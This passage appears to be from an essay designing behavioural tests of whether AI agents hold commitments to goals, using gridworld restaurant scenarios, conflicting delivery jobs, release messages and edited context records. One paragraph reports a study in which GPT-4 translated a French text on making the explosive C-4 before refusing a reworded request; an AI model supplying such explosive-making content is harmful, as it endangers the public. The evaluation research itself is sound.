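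Suppose a car's policy gives a 70 per cent chance of hitting a pedestrian, when the most dangerous policy would give 90 per cent and the safest 10. The quotient is (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75. The denominator, 0.8, is the car's scope of agency, or how much its choice of policy can change the chance of a collision. In the accident that Cano Córdoba and colleagues simulated, the quotient was 0.73 but the scope was only 0.18, too low for a verdict. They therefore added variations of the scene, for example with a less slippery road. Over 21 versions the quotient averaged 0.84 and the scope 0.50, and they concluded that this was evidence of intentional behaviour.

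They suggest that the quotient can also be read as a measure of commitment, though they leave reconsideration and conflicting intentions to future work. One obstacle is that their basic model gives the agent no memory. The agent takes the same action whenever it is in the same situation, however it got there, so an earlier choice can't affect what it does later unless the situation includes a record of that choice. They note that the definitions extend to agents with memory, though this takes more computation.

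In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) defines an agent as committed to a goal if, from some point on, its intention quotient stays high whenever the goal is feasible and not yet achieved. This sensibly lets the agent stop when it succeeds or when success becomes too unlikely. But the definition doesn't mention rival goals, and the starting point can be anywhere. An agent that walks left until the drift and right afterwards counts as committed to the restaurant on the right. Read literally, the definition even allows the starting point to be the moment of arrival, when nothing more is required, so every agent that reached a goal would count as having been committed to it. A tester could repair this by setting the starting point in advance, at the agent's first turn towards a restaurant, and then making the other restaurant better.

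Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied the language model GPT-OSS-20B on grids like those in the restaurant game. They told it to reach a goal square, compared its moves with the shortest routes, and trained small programs called probes to read its plans from its internal activity. One type of probe could predict the next move 66 per cent of the time after the model had reasoned. It predicted all of the next five moves 7 per cent of the time from activity recorded before the reasoning, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing, so the model had some information about moves it had not yet made. But the experiment tested goal pursuit rather than commitment, because the researchers assigned the goal, never made another goal better, and showed the model the whole grid, so it could work out its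 route afresh at every step.

These results are still useful for designing a test of commitment. The model's moves were all optimal on open grids, but only 67 per cent were optimal in mazes, where a tester could easily mistake a wrong turn for stubbornness. A test should therefore use open grids. When one of two equally short routes contained a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. An agent can thus favour one of two equally good options, so a tester should keep swapping their positions and descriptions.

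*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes FIT-Eval, a protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari that includes a score for "temporal commitment", meaning whether a system maintains its goals across time. This score could help someone choose an assistant, but an agent could score well just by obeying an instruction that stays in its context.

### The problem of switching costs

The drift in the restaurant game suggests a better test. Suppose it leaves an agent six steps from the left restaurant, its original goal, and four from the right one. A plain reward maximiser goes right, but if changing its goal costs it the equivalent of three steps, it compares 6 with 4 + 3 = 7 and carries on to the left. A committed agent would do exactly the same. In general, the maximiser stays as long as

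distance to the original goal − distance to the other goal < switching cost.

Switching goals may take an agent extra computation even if its designers add no penalty for switching. *Investigating the Role of Representation Switching Costs in Goal Persistence Bias* proposes that people persist with worse goals partly because a new goal requires them to represent what they see differently, which takes computation. A program that has encoded a map around the left restaurant might have the same difficulty.

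A tester can find out how large the cost would have to be by varying the gap between the two distances. If the left restaurant is eight steps away and the right one still four, a maximiser with a cost of 3 compares 8 with 7 and switches. An agent that carries on must have a cost of at least 4, if it has one at all. Real agents also make some choices at random. If the chance of staying is 1 / (1 + e^(gap − cost)), a common way to model this, a maximiser would stay this often:

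| The other restaurant is closer by | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No switching cost** | 50% | 12% | 2% | under 1% |
| **Switching cost of 3** | 95% | 73% | 27% | 5% |

The 73 per cent at a gap of two steps is close to the 70 per cent of people who kept their goal in the first restaurant experiment, so we can learn little from testing a single gap.

Psychologists have already varied how hard it is to stay with a goal in other tasks. In *A Hierarchical Attractor Network Model of perceptual versus intentional decision updates*, people chose a colour and also judged which way some dots were moving. If they changed their minds about the dots, they could move to a nearby target of a different colour or make more effort to keep their colour, though nobody told them to keep it. Schulz and a colleague predict that people will reconsider only if the goal loses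 its value or becomes much harder to pursue. If so, the rate of staying should remain high as the gap grows and then fall steeply, but in the table it falls gradually from the start.

One advantage of testing an artificial agent is that the tester can measure how long it takes to replan. Suppose a program can find a new route in a tenth of the time it takes to make one step. If it walks four extra steps rather than change its goal, saving replanning time doesn't explain why. The tester could also display both routes at every step, so that the agent doesn't have to work them out.

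Even so, varying the gap alone can't identify commitment, because Bratman's planner also reconsiders when an alternative is good enough. If its filter override lets through any alternative more than three steps better, the planner will switch at about the same point as a maximiser with a switching penalty of three steps.

### Choosing a route or being placed on it

If commitment comes from settling a question, it should matter whether the agent chose its goal. One proposal is to compare agents that have chosen the left restaurant (choosers) with agents that the tester has moved along the same path (passengers). Both see the same map, travel through the same cells and face the same way. The same drift then leaves both six steps from the left restaurant and four from the right, after which the passengers can move freely.

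If the difficulty of switching comes from changing direction, choosers and ordinary passengers should stay equally often. But choosers have also worked out a route to the left restaurant and paid attention to it, so they may find it harder to change how they represent the map. To allow for this, the tester could add attentive passengers, who have to report the shortest route to the left restaurant at every step but did not choose to go there. Suppose 70 per cent of choosers, 40 per cent of attentive passengers and 10 per cent of ordinary passengers stay. Preparing the route would then account for 30 percentage points of the difference between choosers and ordinary passengers, and choosing for the other 30. If choosers and attentive passengers stayed equally often, choosing would have no additional effect.

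This comparison can mislead, because agents that choose the left restaurant may simply prefer it. Suppose a group of reward maximisers has no commitment, but half of them prefer the left restaurant by the equivalent of three steps and half prefer the right one by as much. After the drift, every chooser stays, since its preference outweighs the two extra steps. But if the tester puts passengers on a path at random, half of them will be heading for the restaurant they like less, and these will leave. So 100 per cent of choosers stay and only 50 per cent of passengers do, which looks like a large effect of choosing.

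A tester can avoid this by letting each agent choose freely, then resetting it to its starting state and making it a passenger on the route it chose. Any lasting preference will then affect both groups equally, and in this example all the passengers would stay too.

### When the switching cost is the commitment

Suppose choosers still stay with their goal more often than attentive passengers when replanning takes no effort. Someone who thinks the agent is a reward maximiser can reply that choosing a goal creates a penalty for giving it up, and a maximiser with such a penalty can match any result in the comparison. But anyone who gives this reply accepts that the agent acquires a new state when it chooses, and that this state favours the chosen goal beyond its merits, which is much of what Bratman means by commitment.

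The psychologists Holton, Niv and O'Reilly suggest in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* that attachment to a chosen goal may help people use their mental resources efficiently, protect the goal from interference, and stay motivated when there is no immediate reward. If a switching cost had these effects in an artificial agent, it might be the mechanism of the agent's commitment rather than an alternative to it. The dispute over whether the agent has a commitment or just a switching cost would then resemble the one over whether an intention is just a desire and a belief, which may not matter for design.

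It could still matter whether the agent weighs the alternative. A maximiser with a switching cost compares both restaurants and finds that staying is better, while Bratman's planner does not normally consider the alternative. A tester could check directly whether some programs compute the distance to the right-hand restaurant. The tester could also offer a small bonus for eating there and mark it only on the map. If the bonus is worth 1.5 steps, a maximiser with a switching cost of 3 should switch, because 4 + 3 − 1.5 = 5.5, which is less than 6. An agent that has stopped considering the other restaurant will miss the bonus. Announcing the bonus loudly would spoil the test by prompting the agent to reconsider.

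### Two choices that clash

A penalty for changing course also doesn't explain why an agent should turn down a new commitment that conflicts with an old one. The proposed consistency test checks whether the agent does so. Suppose an agent manages deliveries with a single van. On Monday it can accept a job in the north for Friday morning, and on Tuesday one in the south for the same morning. The jobs conflict because each requires the van. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* treats such preconditions as assumptions that an intention rests on, and two intentions can conflict through their assumptions even if neither mentions the other.

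If the agent accepts the northern job with probability 0.6 and the southern one with probability 0.5, and the decisions are independent, it will accept both in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 per cent of runs. In a hundred runs, chance would usually produce between 21 and 39 such clashes. As few as 10 would be good evidence that the decisions are connected. If the agent were fully consistent and kept its first promise, that promise would constrain its second choice, as an intention should. It would accept the southern job only when it had refused the northern one, and so in half of the remaining 40 per cent of runs, or 20 per cent overall instead of 50.

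A low rate of clashes can also arise without any constraint. Suppose the agent's preferences vary, so that in half the runs it accepts northern jobs with probability 0.9 and southern ones with probability 0.2, and in the other half with probabilities 0.3 and 0.8. The averages are still 0.6 and 0.5, but it will accept both jobs in only (0.18 + 0.24) / 2 = 21 per cent of runs. The tester should therefore repeat the test with two vans, so that the jobs no longer conflict. If the agent accepts both jobs 21 per cent of the time whether it has one van or two, its first decision has not constrained its second.

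Joint planning is a more serious problem. A reward maximiser that is given both offers together will compare all four combinations and never accept both jobs if it can be paid for only one, so it will avoid clashes even though it has no intentions. The tester must therefore make the second offer unpredictable and keep it hidden until the agent has answered the first. Even then, a maximiser can avoid a clash without having intentions, because it will detect on Tuesday that the van is busy.

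To exclude this explanation, the tester could pay the agent for each job it accepts and not penalise it for jobs it fails to do. The values of the two offers would vary independently, with the northern job worth accepting in 60 per cent of runs and the southern one in 50 per cent. A maximiser that understood these terms would accept both jobs, and so clash, in 30 per cent of runs. An agent that clashed less often would be giving up reward to keep its plans consistent. Cheng and colleagues use the same reasoning and compare their design to the Stroop effect, in which people automatically read a word even though this slows them in naming the colour of its ink.

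A high rate of clashes under these terms would not prove that the agent has no intentions. It might accept both jobs just to collect the money, without intending to do either, as Bratman's video-game player tries for both targets without intending to hit either. A second version of the test should therefore charge for missed jobs and let the agent cancel one before Friday. A clash counts only if both jobs are still in the plan after the chance to cancel, because an agent that accepts the southern job and cancels the northern one has revised its plan rather than made it inconsistent. When the southern job pays slightly more, a maximiser without a switching cost will take it and cancel the northern one, while a committed agent will usually refuse it.

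In both versions, the tester should check in separate runs that the agent knows one van cannot do both jobs. If the agent doesn't know this, accepting both jobs is a factual mistake about what one van can do. Asking in the same run could remind the agent of the conflict.

### Letting go of a goal

A test of commitment needs to check when an agent gives up a goal as well as whether it persists, because a rigid agent that never gave one up would do very well on tests of perseverance. Cohen and Levesque's agents may drop a goal once they believe it has been achieved or is impossible, or once the reason for it no longer holds. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency (2026)* similarly gives every intention in its formal model both a persistence condition and a termination condition, but it doesn't provide a way to find out whether an agent meets this definition.

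The proposed release test gives the agent one of four messages after it has turned towards the left restaurant:

- The restaurant has closed, so the goal is impossible.
- A waiter has brought the meal out, so the goal is achieved.
- Restaurants no longer earn any points, so the goal is pointless.
- The restaurant has painted its door, which changes nothing.

A committed agent should keep going after hearing about the door and give up the goal in the other three cases. If the restaurant has closed, it should also look for another way to eat. An agent that keeps walking after every message may be following a habit or may not have taken in the news, so the tester should check that it can report what it heard. A reward maximiser will also give up the goal at the right times, so the release test distinguishes commitment only from rigidity. The drift and the clashing jobs are needed to distinguish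 it from maximising reward.

The same test can apply to means. Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in a grid with no door, and their model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. In a release test, the grid would start with a locked door, which the tester would remove once the agent had set off for the key. If the agent still collected the key in about 17 per cent of runs, it would only be showing its usual tendency to pick up keys. A rate of 80 per cent would suggest that it was still pursuing the key as a means after the key had stopped being useful.

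The wording of the messages also matters. In a test by Ward and colleagues, GPT-4 translated a French text on making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. By their definition, GPT-4 had apparently intended to teach him. But the added sentence may just have drawn attention to the danger. Similarly, a message that a restaurant is closed could make an agent turn back just because it mentions a problem. The harmless message should therefore sound similar, for example by announcing that the restaurant has closed its upstairs room.

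### Changing the written record

Tests of language models need a further control, because the text in an agent's context may contain its earlier choice. *The Narrative Continuity Test (2025)* describes goal persistence as keeping an objective "until completion, revision, or expiry". It claims that current language models treat each turn as a new problem and take their objectives from the latest prompt. The agents that continued another agent's drift from its goal fit this description fairly well.

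Suppose a model writes that it will go to the restaurant on the right and moves its figure a few steps towards it. The tester then stops the run, places the figure six steps from the left restaurant and four from the right, and changes the record to say that the model chose the left. If the model now goes left, it is following the record against both its actual choice and the shorter route. In another version, the tester removes the whole record, including the earlier moves, because they would reveal the choice. If the agent has a notebook or other stored memory, the tester must change that too.

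Removing the record of an agent's choice may remove the intention itself, so an agent that then drops its goal may still have been committed to it beforehand. Removal can show where the choice is stored. If a model returns to its first goal in 90 per cent of runs with the record and 50 per cent without it, its persistence depends on the record.

An ordinary language model computes its internal activity from the text in its context, so if a tester pastes in exactly the words the model would have written, its internal state is the same as if it had written them. The comparison between choosers and passengers therefore has to vary what the record states about who chose, rather than who actually wrote it. One record could read "I chose the left restaurant", another "The system moved me towards the left restaurant", and a third "Another player chose the left restaurant", all followed by the same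 moves and the same drift. If the model stays with the left restaurant equally often after all three, it is probably just continuing the moves. If it stays more often after reading that it chose, it treats a recorded decision of its own differently from other information. It is harder to say whether the model has then settled the question or is imitating people who have. The van test may help, because a model that only continued patterns would be less likely to turn down a job when it had to work out for itself that the job conflicted with an earlier promise.

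### What each explanation predicts

The table below gives the main predictions. The column on clashing jobs applies to an agent that is paid for accepting a job and loses nothing by missing it.

| Explanation | The other goal becomes slightly better | Choosers and attentive passengers | Clashing jobs | The goal becomes impossible or pointless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain reward maximiser** | Switches | No difference | About 30% | Drops it |
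| **Maximiser with a cost of changing route** | Stays if the gap is below the cost | No difference | About 30% | Drops it |
| **Habit of carrying on** | Stays, even if the gap is large | No difference | About 30% | Keeps it |
| **Following the record** | Goes where the record points | Depends on what the record says | Fewer if the record makes the conflict obvious | May keep it |
| **Commitment** | Stays unless the gap is large | Choosers stay more often | Well below 30% | Drops it |

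In most columns of the table, at least one other explanation predicts the same result as commitment, so an agent would have to produce the whole pattern to give evidence of commitment. A maximiser whose switching penalty arises only from choosing would match commitment everywhere except on the clashing jobs. If it also had a penalty for accepting jobs that conflict with its plans, no result in the table could distinguish it from a committed agent.
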